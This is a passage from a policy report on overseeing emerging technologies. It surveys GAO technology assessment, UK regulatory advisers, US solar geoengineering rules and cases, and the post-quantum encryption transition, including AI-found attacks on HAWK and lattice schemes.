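The team has tried to avoid OTA's slowness. Besides full assessments, it writes two-page briefings in about three months and answers some questions from members within a day. It can also start an assessment without waiting for a request, as it did for fusion energy in 2023. Its reports list policy options, much as OTA's did. For example, a report on forecasting storms and wildfires with AI suggested ways to fill data gaps that make predictions worse in rural areas.

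*Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) lists 44 assessments that the team had completed or begun between 2019 and April 2026. At least eight were about AI, and others covered quantum technology, cloud seeding and brain-computer interfaces. The team has also begun publishing papers on technologies that are still some way off, which is close to the early warning that Congress wanted in 1972. The most recent papers cover neural implants, general-purpose robots and the removal of debris from orbit.

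The effect of this work is less clear. Orice Williams Brown, GAO's acting head, gave the Senate a long list of laws that drew on GAO's work, but most of her examples concern health spending, benefits, fraud and defence, which are an auditor's traditional subjects. Auditors can usually calculate how much money an audit saved, but an assessment that helps Congress avoid a bad decision about a new technology produces no such figure.

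Belonging to a large agency has probably given the team some protection. The Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* warned that proposed cuts could eliminate 2,200 GAO jobs and end its technology assessment work. Congress instead kept GAO's appropriation flat at $812 million for 2026. A flat budget still shrinks the agency, because pay and health costs rise. Brown's request for 2027 is for more money, but it would still leave GAO with about 10% fewer staff than at the end of 2024.

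### Britain's advisers on regulation

Britain also has bodies that work across technologies, but their main purpose is to get new products to market sooner. The Regulatory Horizons Council is an independent committee of experts that advises the government on changing regulation. Under its charter, published in February (Regulatory Horizons Council, 2026), it is to advise on reforms that would support the "rapid and safe introduction" of innovations. The Council makes no rules, and ministers can ignore its recommendations.

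They have sometimes taken the Council's advice. In 2021 it recommended leaving fusion power plants under the Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive, instead of licensing them like conventional nuclear reactors, and the Energy Act 2023 took that approach. This was a good question for a broad committee, because fusion was new enough that nobody had settled who should regulate it, and a nuclear regulator might have favoured its own licensing system. The Council has also studied other fields, including quantum technology.

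The government created the Regulatory Innovation Office inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in October 2024, and the Council became part of it a year later. The office tries to remove obstacles that existing regulators create for new products. It started with space, drones, AI in healthcare and engineering biology. It relies on persuasion, targets agreed with individual regulators and a modest amount of money. In its first year it awarded £8.9 million through the Regulators' Pioneer Fund, which pays regulators and local authorities to try new approaches.

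The Regulatory Innovation Office's *One Year On* reports that the office has worked with more than 150 businesses and 40 regulators. These figures measure activity but do not show whether any product reached users sooner or more safely. In July, *Lack of metrics for the UK's Regulatory Innovation Office criticized by lawmakers* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that members of Parliament and peers had pressed the office's chair, David Willetts, for evidence of its effect on the economy. He replied that the office tracks specific cases through its agreements with regulators but publishes no further measures of its own.

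Its place in government is not settled either. Civil Service World's *Regulation ‘too often the default response’ to policy problems, report warns* covers a proposal to move the office's responsibilities and staff to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across departments. The move might give the office more influence over regulators that answer to other ministers. It would not make the office a watchdog for dangerous technology, because its remit is based on the assumption that regulation is holding innovation back.

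### A merged department or a coordinator for each field

J. Clarence Davies, a former official of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), wanted a broad body with real powers. In *Oversight of Next Generation Nanotechnology* (2009), he argued that existing agencies could not cope with nanotechnology (the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre) or the complicated products that would follow it. He thought larger budgets and small changes to the rules would not be enough, because the agencies suffered from "bureaucratic ossification" as well as a lack of money.

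Davies's proposed Department of Environmental and Consumer Protection would have regulated products, controlled and monitored pollution, and assessed new technologies. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Nanolessons for Revamping Government Oversight of Technology* (2009) lists the six bodies it would have absorbed: the EPA, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, two agencies for safety at work, the US Geological Survey and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. According to Bergeson's *PEN Report on Oversight of Next Generation Nanotechnology Recommends New Federal Agency* (2009), Davies wanted science to come first, with oversight as a strong second component.

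This plan is attractive because the people who spotted a danger would work for the department that could act on it, whereas OTA's analysts could only hope that a committee would read their report. But Davies expected many of the changes to take a decade or more, and Congress never created the department. Courts could also still have struck down the department's rules, which was NHTSA's main difficulty. All six agencies deal with physical harm to people or the environment, so they would have been useful for geoengineering but had little to offer on encryption or most of the harms from AI.

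In *Coordinating Technology Governance* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015), the law professor Gary Marchant and the ethicist Wendell Wallach instead proposed a separate "governance coordinating committee" for each technology. Each committee would keep track of what agencies, companies, standards bodies and campaigners were already doing, point out gaps and contradictions, bring the parties together and give the public a reliable source of information, but it would not make rules. When it found a gap, it would look first for a voluntary remedy, such as an industry code, and propose legislation only if nothing else would work. A council of representatives from the committees would share information and look for problems that affected more than one field.

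Marchant and Wallach used nanotechnology as a warning. By their count, it had more than a dozen significant voluntary schemes, along with several federal agencies and numerous research centres, but nobody was responsible for coordinating them. They suggested that a committee could get its way by playing the parties off against each other, for instance by telling an industry to police itself or face a more bureaucratic law.

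That threat works only if the industry believes that legislators will follow the committee's advice. Marchant and Wallach admit that they cannot fully explain where the committee's authority would come from, and they call funding probably the hardest question. One of their precedents, the International Council on Nanotechnology, charged industrial members $50,000 a year, which made some campaign groups reluctant to take part. It is no longer active. Two others, the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology and the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, lasted about six years each.

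A coordinator can help when several bodies are getting in each other's way, but it can do little more than publicise the problem when no body has the power to act. Marchant and Wallach recommended AI for a pilot, and Wallach and Marchant (2018), in *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI*, applied the idea to AI and robotics in more detail. Yet in 2015 they had observed that no agency had jurisdiction over AI's potential risks.

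### One body or several

The best argument for a single body is that new technologies pose similar problems for whoever oversees them. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, a George Washington University paper from September 2026, identifies four: information is scarce at first, the technology keeps changing, extreme outcomes are possible, good or bad, and people react to the rules, for example by finding ways around them. The paper recommends "adaptive regulation" as the default, which means reviewing rules on a schedule and revising them as evidence comes in. For extreme outcomes, it suggests planning around specific scenarios before there is any sign of them. It also suggests that where people are likely to evade a rule, governments should prepare to cope with the harm as well as try to prevent it.

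A body that had learned to run such reviews for one technology could reuse much of the method for the next. OTA's health programme did this when it applied cost-effectiveness analysis to vaccines, psychotherapy and gum surgery. But these were all medical treatments, so the staff could compare them by their cost and their effects on health. There is no common measure for comparing a fake intimate image, a broken encryption scheme and a change in the monsoon. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, sensibly says that no single solution fits all emerging technologies, but that common terms and tools can still help.

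Covering many technologies helps an advisory body most in noticing dangers that fall between specialisms, such as the AI discoveries behind the encryption warning of December 2026. But even with experts in both AI and encryption, such a body could not have warned earlier without knowing what was happening inside the AI companies.

The case for separate bodies is much stronger for testing and enforcement. Someone who can find dangerous abilities in an AI model would be little help in measuring how particles behave in the stratosphere, and the two jobs share almost no equipment. The people at risk also differ, which affects who will fund and defend the work. Insurers gain directly from safer cars, but it is hard to name any group that would gain as directly from all three of safer AI, stronger encryption and restraint in geoengineering. A body covering all three would therefore probably depend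 on legislators or a foundation.

Relying on a single body also puts all of its work at risk at once, as OTA's closure showed. Suppose, for illustration, that any oversight body has a 10% chance of losing its funding in a given decade. One body covering three technologies would then have a 10% chance of leaving all three without oversight. If three separate bodies covered them and lost funding independently, the chance of losing all three would be only 0.1%, but the chance of losing at least one would be 27%. The expected number of technologies left without oversight is 0.3 in both cases, so separate bodies are safer only if losing oversight of all three at once is more than three times as bad as losing it for one.

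Splitting the work among several specialized bodies might help, because the survivors could take over some of the work if one closed. But a Congress that wanted savings could cut several of them at once. In 1995 the Senate's budget plan also recommended a 25% cut for GAO. Nor does a narrow remit guarantee that a body will last longer. The US National Center for Health Care Technology, which assessed only medical technology, lasted two years, while OTA lasted more than twenty.

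Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995 but never repealed the act that created it, so it could revive OTA without passing a new founding law. It would need to appropriate funds and appoint a new board and advisory council. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left it out.

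## Solar geoengineering and the agencies that oversee it now

No American agency has the job of deciding whether someone may put reflective particles into the stratosphere. Congress has never passed a law specifically for solar geoengineering, so agencies that mainly do other things oversee it. Anyone planning a release has to consider a 1972 reporting law, air pollution law that may apply, and bans in three states.

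### The duty to report

The Weather Modification Reporting Act covers any activity meant to change the atmosphere artificially. In practice this has mostly meant cloud seeding, in which operators release silver iodide into clouds to get more rain or snow. But the regulations also mention changes to the exchange of solar radiation. Lawyers at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which receives the reports, have concluded that the Act covers solar geoengineering.

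An operator must report to NOAA at least ten days before starting, giving dates, safety information and a map, and again within 45 days of finishing. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $10,000. Congress set that maximum in 1971, and adjusted for inflation it would be over $60,000 today.

NOAA cannot refuse permission or attach conditions. If a company gave ten days' notice that it would spray a million tons of sulphur dioxide, under this Act NOAA could only warn the company and state officials that the plan looked dangerous.

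NOAA does not handle the paperwork well either. *Weather Modification* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, checked a random sample of 111 of the 1,084 files in NOAA's public database against the regulations. It estimated that 78% of initial reports had at least one error, with a margin of 68% to 86%. About a third had no map, and slightly more had an incomplete one. Only 21% of later reports had errors, but they require less information.

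Four of the 1,084 files described solar geoengineering. NOAA had labelled them "marine boundary layer" or "air temperature reduction", or left them unlabelled, and one person who looked for such a report ended up relying on the press instead. The forms have barely changed since 1974. Operators use them to provide a map of the target area and of a "control" area that they leave untreated, which works for two neighbouring mountain ranges but makes little sense for particles that spread around the planet. The University of Houston Law Center (2024) petitioned NOAA for explicit rules on reporting solar geoengineering, but by December 2025 the agency had not updated the forms.

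NOAA does not look for operators who fail to report, and it has never fined one. It has no dedicated budget for this work. A state official told GAO that operators had "no reason to report".

NOAA agreed to GAO's recommendations to write guidance for checking reports, improve the instructions and regularly tell operators and states about the law. Its officials also asked GAO to make clear that NOAA oversees the reporting of weather modification rather than weather modification itself, which is correct under the statute. If NOAA carried out all three recommendations, the public would know more about a release, but NOAA still could not stop it.

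### Make Sunsets and the EPA

Make Sunsets, a start-up founded by Luke Iseman and Andrew Song, releases sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere from balloons and sells "cooling credits" to pay for it. Each credit funds the release of one gram, which the company claims will offset the warming from about a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year.

The company began in Mexico in 2022. *Startup halts geoengineering operation in Mexico* (Hiar, 2023) reported that after the Mexican government cracked down in January 2023, the company announced it would cease operations there "if there were any". *Make Sunsets*, by SRM360, a nonprofit that tracks the field, says the company's current series of launches began that February and lists the location as California.

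GAO describes a solar geoengineering operator that did not know it had to report its activities until NOAA heard about them from outside sources and asked for retroactive reports. GAO does not name the operator, but it was probably Make Sunsets, the only private actor the EPA knew had released material in the United States by July 2025.

On 15 April 2025 the EPA demanded information from Make Sunsets to find out whether the Clean Air Act applied. SRM360 says the company had 30 days to reply. Lee Zeldin, the agency's head, accused it of "polluting the air we breathe". A month earlier he had announced 31 actions to loosen environmental rules, as Inside Climate News' *As EPA Rolls Back Regulations for Large Industrial Polluters* points out. Some of the EPA officials involved had not known about NOAA's database before they started preparing the demand. Make Sunsets answered with the help of two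 former EPA lawyers, according to Green Prophet's *Make America cool again, says Make Sunsets*.

By May 2025 the company Make Sunsets had reported releasing about 0.1 tons of sulphur dioxide, which EPA's *Government Action* calls "an extraordinarily low amount". The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put millions of tons of aerosols into the stratosphere, more than ten million times as much, and cooled the world by about half a degree.

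The tiny quantity is also a legal problem for the EPA. Its officials told GAO that whether the Clean Air Act covers a release can depend on the material and the volume, and cloud seeders normally stay below the Act's reporting thresholds. In July 2025 the EPA said it was reviewing whether it could halt solar geoengineering with its existing powers, whether it would need new ones from Congress, or whether another agency should take the lead. A year later it had still issued no rule on the subject (Hester and Segall 2026, *The Case Against Blanket Bans*). Until the EPA decides which part of the Act applies, if any, no one can say what penalty a release would carry. The law is a little clearer at sea, where anyone whose material may end up in the ocean or on sea ice may need an EPA permit.

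Make Sunsets had launched 147 balloons around the time of the EPA's demand and 213 by February 2026, according to its website, as cited in DW's *Why scientists warn of privately funded geoengineering* (2026). On 2 December, Kloosterman's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026) reported that it had 13 months of cash left, so it may run out of money before the EPA decides what to do. The delay has probably done no harm, because 0.1 tons of sulphur dioxide is too little to matter. A delay would be much more worrying if somebody were ready to release a million tons while the EPA was still working out its powers.

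### State bans

Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Tennessee's stated reason, quoted by the Environmental Law Institute, was that the risk to health and the environment "is currently not well understood". Much of the political support for such bills comes from the false belief that aircraft trails contain deliberately sprayed chemicals. Hester and Segall count 133 bills in 38 states since 2023, nearly all of which failed.

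Florida's law makes a release a felony with a fine of up to $100,000. Public airports must file monthly reports on aircraft that might carry weather modification equipment, and residents can report suspicious activity in the sky on a state website. Hester and Segall say these measures have turned up no documented violations. That alone wouldn't prove much, since a ban that everyone obeys would have the same result. But under Florida's earlier licensing system for weather modification, the state's environment department received no applications in 68 years, so the state is now paying to prevent something nobody had asked to do there.

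Critics also say the bans stop research. Florida's ban, as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research*, covers releases made "for the express purpose of affecting the temperature, weather, climate, or intensity of sunlight". On that wording, a scientist could still run climate models in Florida. It is less clear whether she could release a kilogram of particles to see how they clump together, and most universities would probably not risk criminal prosecution by allowing it.

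### Stardust's own rules

Stardust Solutions, an American-Israeli company, has far more money than Make Sunsets. It raised $60 million in 2025, and GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) puts its funding at $75 million. The maximum fine for failing to report to NOAA is $10,000, one six-thousandth of what Stardust raised in 2025. The company wants to sell governments a patented particle, along with systems to spray millions of tons of it about 12 miles up and track where it goes.

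In April 2026 Stardust published 14 pages of guidelines for the whole field. *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* (Hiar, 2026) reports that they call for materials that are safe for people and the environment, systems that can be scaled up or down, and precise monitoring tools. Stardust said it would treat its principles as a voluntary code of conduct. Its leaders have consistently said they would allow the technology to be used only if a national government decided it was safe and necessary.

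These aims are sensible, but it is hard to settle who decides that a particle is safe, and no outsider can penalise Stardust for breaking a voluntary code. The promise to wait for governments has a similar weakness, because Stardust would judge which governments qualify. Its chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, told DW that the company would work only with governments that have "adequate regulatory frameworks".

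Stardust later released papers describing its particles, and Thompson (2026) responded in *Reading the Signals*. Thompson runs DSG, an organisation that promotes public deliberation about solar geoengineering. He welcomes the publication and accepts that people can deliberate better about a concrete option. But he thinks the company presented its work like a product launch, which invites the public to debate whether to deploy before anyone has settled how research should proceed and who should have a say. He also objects to Stardust proposing a technical scheme for countries to coordinate their spraying. The scheme relies on a class of particles that Stardust is positioned to supply and a tagging technique that it is patenting. If governments adopted the scheme, they might find it hard to buy from anyone else.

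David Keith, a University of Chicago professor, told DW that competition can be great for products that are easy to test, but that he is much more sceptical of private money where "the whole issue is trust". Stardust says its particle is chemically inert in the stratosphere, but Keith replies that a particle may be reactive and dangerous by the time it reaches the lower atmosphere.

Yedvab's best reply is that governments might decide in ten years that they need this technology, and it would be much worse if nobody had done the engineering by then. He also said in February 2026 that Stardust would do no outdoor testing for now. Neither point is a reason for the company to write the rules, and he says he has been telling policymakers that the field needs robust oversight.

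### ARIA and two cancelled experiments

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) oversees solar geoengineering research through its funding. It is funding 22 projects, five of which include small outdoor experiments, and has set up an independent committee to guide their governance. Talati (2025), who sits on that committee, describes the arrangement in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*. ARIA is also accountable to elected officials, and the public can request its documents under environmental information rules. Just Security's *As Solar Geoengineering Enters its Startup Phase* puts ARIA's commitment at over $74 million, about the same as Stardust's total funding.

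Researchers have good reason to cooperate with a body that pays them. But ARIA's oversight covers only the work it funds, so if Stardust ran an identical experiment in Britain with its own money, the committee would have no authority over it. Other British rules might still apply. Solar Geoengineering Updates (2026) reports that the Scottish government, which opposes the technology, says any project there would have to follow planning and consent procedures with full public consultation.

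A committee does not guarantee that an experiment will go ahead, either. In 2014 Harvard researchers proposed SCoPEx, which would have released a few kilograms of calcium carbonate from a balloon to study the effect on the surrounding air. Harvard appointed an advisory committee in 2019, again with Talati as a member. In 2021 the team planned to test the balloon platform in a Sami community in Sweden, without releasing any particles, but called off the test after Sami leaders objected and the committee advised against it. Harvard's project ended in March 2024.

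In Alameda, California, University of Washington researchers sprayed sea salt from the USS Hornet to study how to brighten clouds. They had checked that this was legal, but they began engaging the public only after the experiment had started. The city council stopped it, although independent studies found no harm to health or the environment. City officials whom GAO does not name, but whose account matches Alameda's, said they had stopped a project because they lacked information and had not known about NOAA's reporting process. A register that local officials knew how to use might have prevented some of these problems for both the city and the researchers.

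Talati reports that some scientists have started to wonder whether being less open would be safer for their work. Thompson concludes instead that both experiments failed because the researchers had not first obtained public consent. The Alameda experiment supports his view better than SCoPEx does, since SCoPEx had a formal committee for five years and was still cancelled. Talati thinks it was cancelled because Harvard introduced the committee too late and because no single university can work out the rules by itself.

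### A registry, a permit or a ban

Talati wants a coordinated oversight structure that can enforce standards as well as give guidance. Thompson emphasises public registries of research, disclosure of funding and a real role for the communities affected. But Talati says no existing institution, including any UN agency, is both able and willing to run such a system internationally.

Others would rather rule the technology out. DW mentions calls for an international non-use agreement, and the French Academy of Sciences has called for a ban. Critics worry that politicians would cut emissions less, and some Indian researchers warn that solar geoengineering could reduce monsoon rain. A more fundamental objection is that nobody could ever govern control of the planet's temperature fairly. If that is right, a permit system would mainly give legitimacy to something that shouldn't be done.

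The usual argument against a ban is that it would push research towards less accountable people and leave governments ignorant in an emergency. This is a good argument against banning research, but a much weaker one against banning use. In December 2024, the EU's scientific advisers recommended research into the technology's effects but an EU-wide moratorium on its use. Ocean fertilisation, which adds iron to the sea to feed plankton that absorb carbon, is a partial precedent. An amendment on marine geoengineering agreed in 2013 allows research but not commercial use, though Just Security notes that few countries have ratified it. The case for banning research as well depends on the claim that research makes use more likely, and there is little evidence either way.

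The third option is to give existing agencies more power. Hester and Segall have drafted a law for Texas under which the state's environmental regulator would issue permits for stratospheric releases above a set amount. An applicant would have to assess the risks, carry liability insurance and plan how to monitor the results. The regulator would give 60 days' notice, hold a public hearing, publish every application and permit, and require a way to stop in an emergency. Violations would carry penalties of up to $50,000 a day, and large releases without a permit would be a felony. The environmental lawyer Edward Parson calls the proposal "necessary, constructive, and well-reasoned" in SRM360's *Beyond the Ban*.

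The draft would supply most of what American law lacks, namely permits, compulsory monitoring, proper publication and somebody to pay for damage. But it has several gaps:

- It leaves the threshold blank. The authors want to catch only releases with substantial environmental impacts, so Make Sunsets would probably not need a permit.
- The authors say the law covers anything launched from within the state, but the draft text covers only releases into the stratosphere "above the state of Texas". A plane could take off from Houston and spray over the Gulf.
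- It forbids any release that changes a county's rainfall by more than 10%. Rainfall often varies by more than that from one year to the next, so the regulator would struggle to show that a release was responsible.
- Before granting a permit, the regulator must find that the risks of the release are substantially smaller than the risks of refusing it. For a large release, this would mean asking a Texas agency to judge what is best for the world's climate.

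The last problem is a strong reason to make the decision at federal level, and the proposal would let states defer to an equivalent federal law. But it is a weaker reason to create a new federal agency. NOAA had four solar geoengineering reports in its database, and FAS reports that SRM360's worldwide list of outdoor experiments between 2008 and 2028 has 14 entries, three of them completed. A dedicated regulator would have very little to do and might go years without deciding a case. Congress could instead give the EPA explicit power to permit or forbid large releases, and fund NOAA to monitor them. NOAA already has some of the expertise, because it has worked with NASA to sample particles in the lower stratosphere. GAO says the technology for large-scale spraying is still immature, so there is probably time to do this before anyone needs a permit.

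### Effects across borders

GAO considers it almost certain that solar geoengineering would affect other states or countries. Florida can forbid launches from its territory but cannot keep out particles released over Georgia. Make Sunsets showed that a small operator can easily respond to one country's rules by working in another.

International law provides little additional oversight. The Environmental Modification Convention covers only hostile uses, so it may not apply to a country that says it is trying to cool the planet, according to Just Security. A 2010 resolution under the Convention on Biological Diversity urges restraint but is not binding. Governments have struggled to agree even on studying the issue. In 2024, Switzerland proposed a UN expert panel but withdrew the proposal after a group of African countries and others objected.

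A company could also operate from the high seas, outside any country's territory. This may be less dangerous than it sounds, because the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the climate. But *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) argues that governments and companies increasingly seem to be pursuing geoengineering for strategic advantage.

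A national regulator could still control launches from its own territory, publish plans early enough for other governments to object, and share its measurements with them. But it could not consent on behalf of people abroad. The Texas draft forbids material cross-border effects without the consent of "an affected state". If "state" includes foreign countries, the draft comes close to forbidding any release large enough to cool the planet.

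Compensation would be difficult even if every government cooperated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that spraying raises the yearly chance of drought in some region from 10% to 15%. Spraying would then cause a third of the droughts, but nobody could tell which ones. A court that required proof that spraying had more likely than not caused a particular drought would reject every claim, because two-thirds of the droughts would have happened anyway. Requiring insurance would not help, since the insurer pays only when the operator is liable. A fund could avoid this problem by paying a third of the losses from every drought, but farmers abroad could rely on it only if their governments and the spraying country had agreed beforehand on the estimated share of droughts caused by spraying and on who would pay.

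## Quantum computing and the work of standards bodies

Unlike solar geoengineering, the threat that quantum computers pose to encryption has had a federal institute working on it for ten years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards but cannot make private companies adopt them. Whether quantum computing needs its own regulator depends mostly on what this arrangement leaves undone.

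### How a quantum computer would break encryption

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret. Each user publishes one key and keeps a mathematically related one private. In RSA, one of the oldest methods, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who found the primes could work out the private key. In the common 2048-bit version, the product has 617 digits. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) estimates that the best attack with ordinary computers would take about 2¹¹² operations, far more than they can perform.

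In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found that a quantum computer could quickly find a large number's prime factors. His algorithm turns factoring into the problem of finding how often a sequence repeats. To factor 15, for example, the sequence can be the remainders when successive powers of 7 are divided by 15. These run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then start again, so the sequence repeats every four steps. Half of four is two, so the next step is to raise 7 to the power of 2, which gives 49. The numbers on either side of 49 reveal the factors, since 48 shares the factor 3 with 15 and 50 shares the factor 5. For a 617-digit number, the sequence is too long for an ordinary computer to find the repeat. A quantum computer can hold many powers in a single quantum state and use interference between them to find how often the sequence repeats.

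Shor's algorithm also breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the other common family of public-key methods. Symmetric encryption, in which both sides already share a key, is much less exposed. The best quantum attack on the 128-bit version of AES, the most widely used symmetric method, needs about 2⁶⁴ sequential steps.

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would let an attacker read encrypted messages and forge digital signatures. With a forged signature, the attacker could pass off a malicious update as a phone maker's own. Attackers can't forge signatures this way until such a computer exists, but the US National Security Agency (2026) says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later.

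The mathematician Michele Mosca reduced the timing to a simple test. An organisation is already late if

*x* + *y* > *z*

where *x* is how long its data must stay secret, *y* is how long it will take to switch encryption and *z* is how long until the machine exists. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years, the switch takes five and the machine arrives in twelve. Everything the hospital sends between the second year and the fifth will still be sensitive when somebody can read it.

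### How large a machine, and how soon

Quantum computers store information in qubits, which are so error-prone that a machine needs many physical qubits to produce one reliable "logical" qubit. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that a machine with 20 million physical qubits could break 2048-bit RSA in about eight hours. In 2025 Gidney, a researcher at Google, lowered the estimate to under a million qubits running for less than a week.

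Estimates of the number of qubits needed have fallen further since. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) lists a design called Pinnacle, which would need fewer than 100,000 qubits, and one from Caltech that might need only 10,000, each made from an atom. In October, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimated 22,593 qubits and a running time of 3.14 days for another kind of hardware.

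A smaller machine may be harder to build, though. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that Pinnacle needs each qubit linked to ten others in a pattern that cannot lie flat on a chip, and would run for nearly a month. Membrey (2026) writes in *AI and encryption* that the best machines with low enough error rates have hundreds of qubits. An attack would therefore need between ten and a hundred times as many qubits on the Caltech estimate, and thousands of times as many on Google's.

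Membrey also cites a Global Risk Institute survey in which experts put the average chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within ten years at between 28% and 49%. The experts chose from bands of probability, and the two figures are the averages of the bottoms and tops of those bands. Membrey's employer, ExpressVPN, has a commercial interest in post-quantum encryption because its product includes it, but even the lower figure is high enough to justify switching to such encryption, given how long the switch takes.

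### NIST's competition

NIST had good reason to choose the replacements in public. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had put a back door into a random-number generator NIST had standardised. NIST withdrew the generator the next year. The affair was a form of capture, although by another part of the government rather than by industry.

In December 2016 NIST invited cryptographers worldwide to submit methods that a quantum computer could not break. It accepted 69 submissions as complete and published them, and researchers spent the next few years attacking each other's designs. NIST kept 26 for a second round in 2019 and 15 for a third in 2020, then chose four in July 2022.

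Two candidates that had looked safe for years were broken late in NIST's evaluation. Rainbow, a signature method, was a finalist when Ward Beullens showed in early 2022 that he could recover a key in a weekend on a laptop. NIST was still considering SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it that summer in about an hour on a single processor core.

In August 2024 NIST published three standards:

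- **ML-KEM** lets two computers agree on a key. It relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.
- **ML-DSA** signs messages and also relies on lattices.
- **SLH-DSA** signs messages using hash functions, which scramble data in a way that is hard to reverse. Its signatures are bulky, but an advance against lattices would not affect it.

In March 2025 NIST chose a fifth method, HQC, as a backup for ML-KEM. Unlike ML-KEM, HQC relies on error-correcting codes, so the two are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

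### Who has to switch, and who has switched

The remedy lies mostly with the users of encryption, so governments have set deadlines for them. NIST's timetable phases out vulnerable methods after 2030 and disallows them after 2035. President Trump's June order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), is stricter for the most sensitive civilian federal systems. They must use post-quantum methods for key agreement by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. The order also requires officials to propose, by 19 December, a 2030 deadline for contractors. From 1 January, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods. Britain's timetable, set in 2025, runs to 2035, but the most important systems are due to switch by 2031. The EU's plan, also from 2025, sets a 2030 deadline for high-risk uses.

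The American order requires agencies to help private operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, with planning, but the operators don't have to switch under the order.

Progress has been very uneven. Key agreement moved fast because a few companies control most browsers and a large share of the servers. Cloudflare, which says it carries about a quarter of internet traffic, started work in 2017 (Caballar, 2026, *Q-Day has already begun. Are you ready?*). In October 2025 it reported that post-quantum key agreement protected more than half of the human traffic it handled. Most of those users got the protection through an automatic browser update.

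Adoption of post-quantum signatures lags behind, partly because of their size. The smallest version of ML-DSA produces signatures of 2,420 bytes, against 64 for a common elliptic-curve method, and a browser may check several of them before it opens a page. Some equipment will need replacing. The NSA warns that a device's built-in code for checking updates may be impossible to change after purchase.

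Preparation is patchy outside the large technology companies. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *How seriously is your business taking the 'Q-Day' threat*, reported in September that many businesses still had not prepared. The first step in the NSA's advice of 2 December is to list where an organisation uses vulnerable cryptography, which suggests that many operators of national security systems do not yet know where they use it. Google aims to finish its own switch to quantum-resistant encryption by 2029, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

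### HAWK

NIST began another competition in 2022 to find more signature methods. One candidate was HAWK, from an international team that included researchers at Leiden University. HAWK had survived two years of expert review and reached the third round. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack on it. Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model working with one researcher, had found the attack in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000.

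The attack exploits a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had used before, effectively halving the strength of the key. A method meant to take 2¹²⁸ steps to break would instead take 2⁶⁴, about 18 quintillion times fewer. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic's program could recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK in about three hours and 42 minutes on one 96-core server. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

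One reading is that open review worked. NIST published the design so that people would attack it, somebody did, and the method was dropped before anyone depended on it. Attacks also eliminated Rainbow and SIKE, without any AI. No regulator had to order a withdrawal, because no cryptographer would keep promoting a signature method after such an attack.

The HAWK attack may also be cause for concern, because a model found in 60 hours what human experts had missed for two years. Surviving years of human scrutiny is the main evidence that any encryption method is secure, and the attack suggests that this evidence is weaker than it was. Anthropic also decided for itself whether and when to publish. A less scrupulous company, or a government, could have kept the attack secret and used it once people had deployed HAWK.

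The first reading fits HAWK better, because the design was public, nobody was using it and the finder had good reason to publish. The second reading fits what happened in the autumn.

### Attacks on methods already in use

On 16 November Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers a new quantum attack on the type of lattice behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that unreleased Claude models found the attack. Some of those cryptographers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new volunteer body of 21 members, which published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) two weeks after the briefing.

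The group found that the attack does not threaten the standards at present. However, the number of operations it needs grows more slowly than experts had expected as *n*, the size of each structured component of the lattice, increases. They had expected roughly exponential growth, so that doubling *n* would square the number of operations. With the number of components fixed, it instead grows roughly as *n* to a power proportional to log *n*. If it were exactly *n* to the power log₂ *n*, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would raise the number of operations only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹.

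Those figures understate the work an attack would take, because they leave out a factor in the exponent that grows with the number of components. The group estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both schemes also keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding components, so the shortcut does not apply directly to how they scale.

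The paper recommends continuing the switch, because a quantum computer could break the old methods with far less effort. It also predicts that the attack will improve soon, so it advises users to choose the highest security level they can support, combine methods that rely on different mathematics, and build systems that can quickly replace one method with another. It urges NIST to standardise a wider range of designs, even if they are less efficient.

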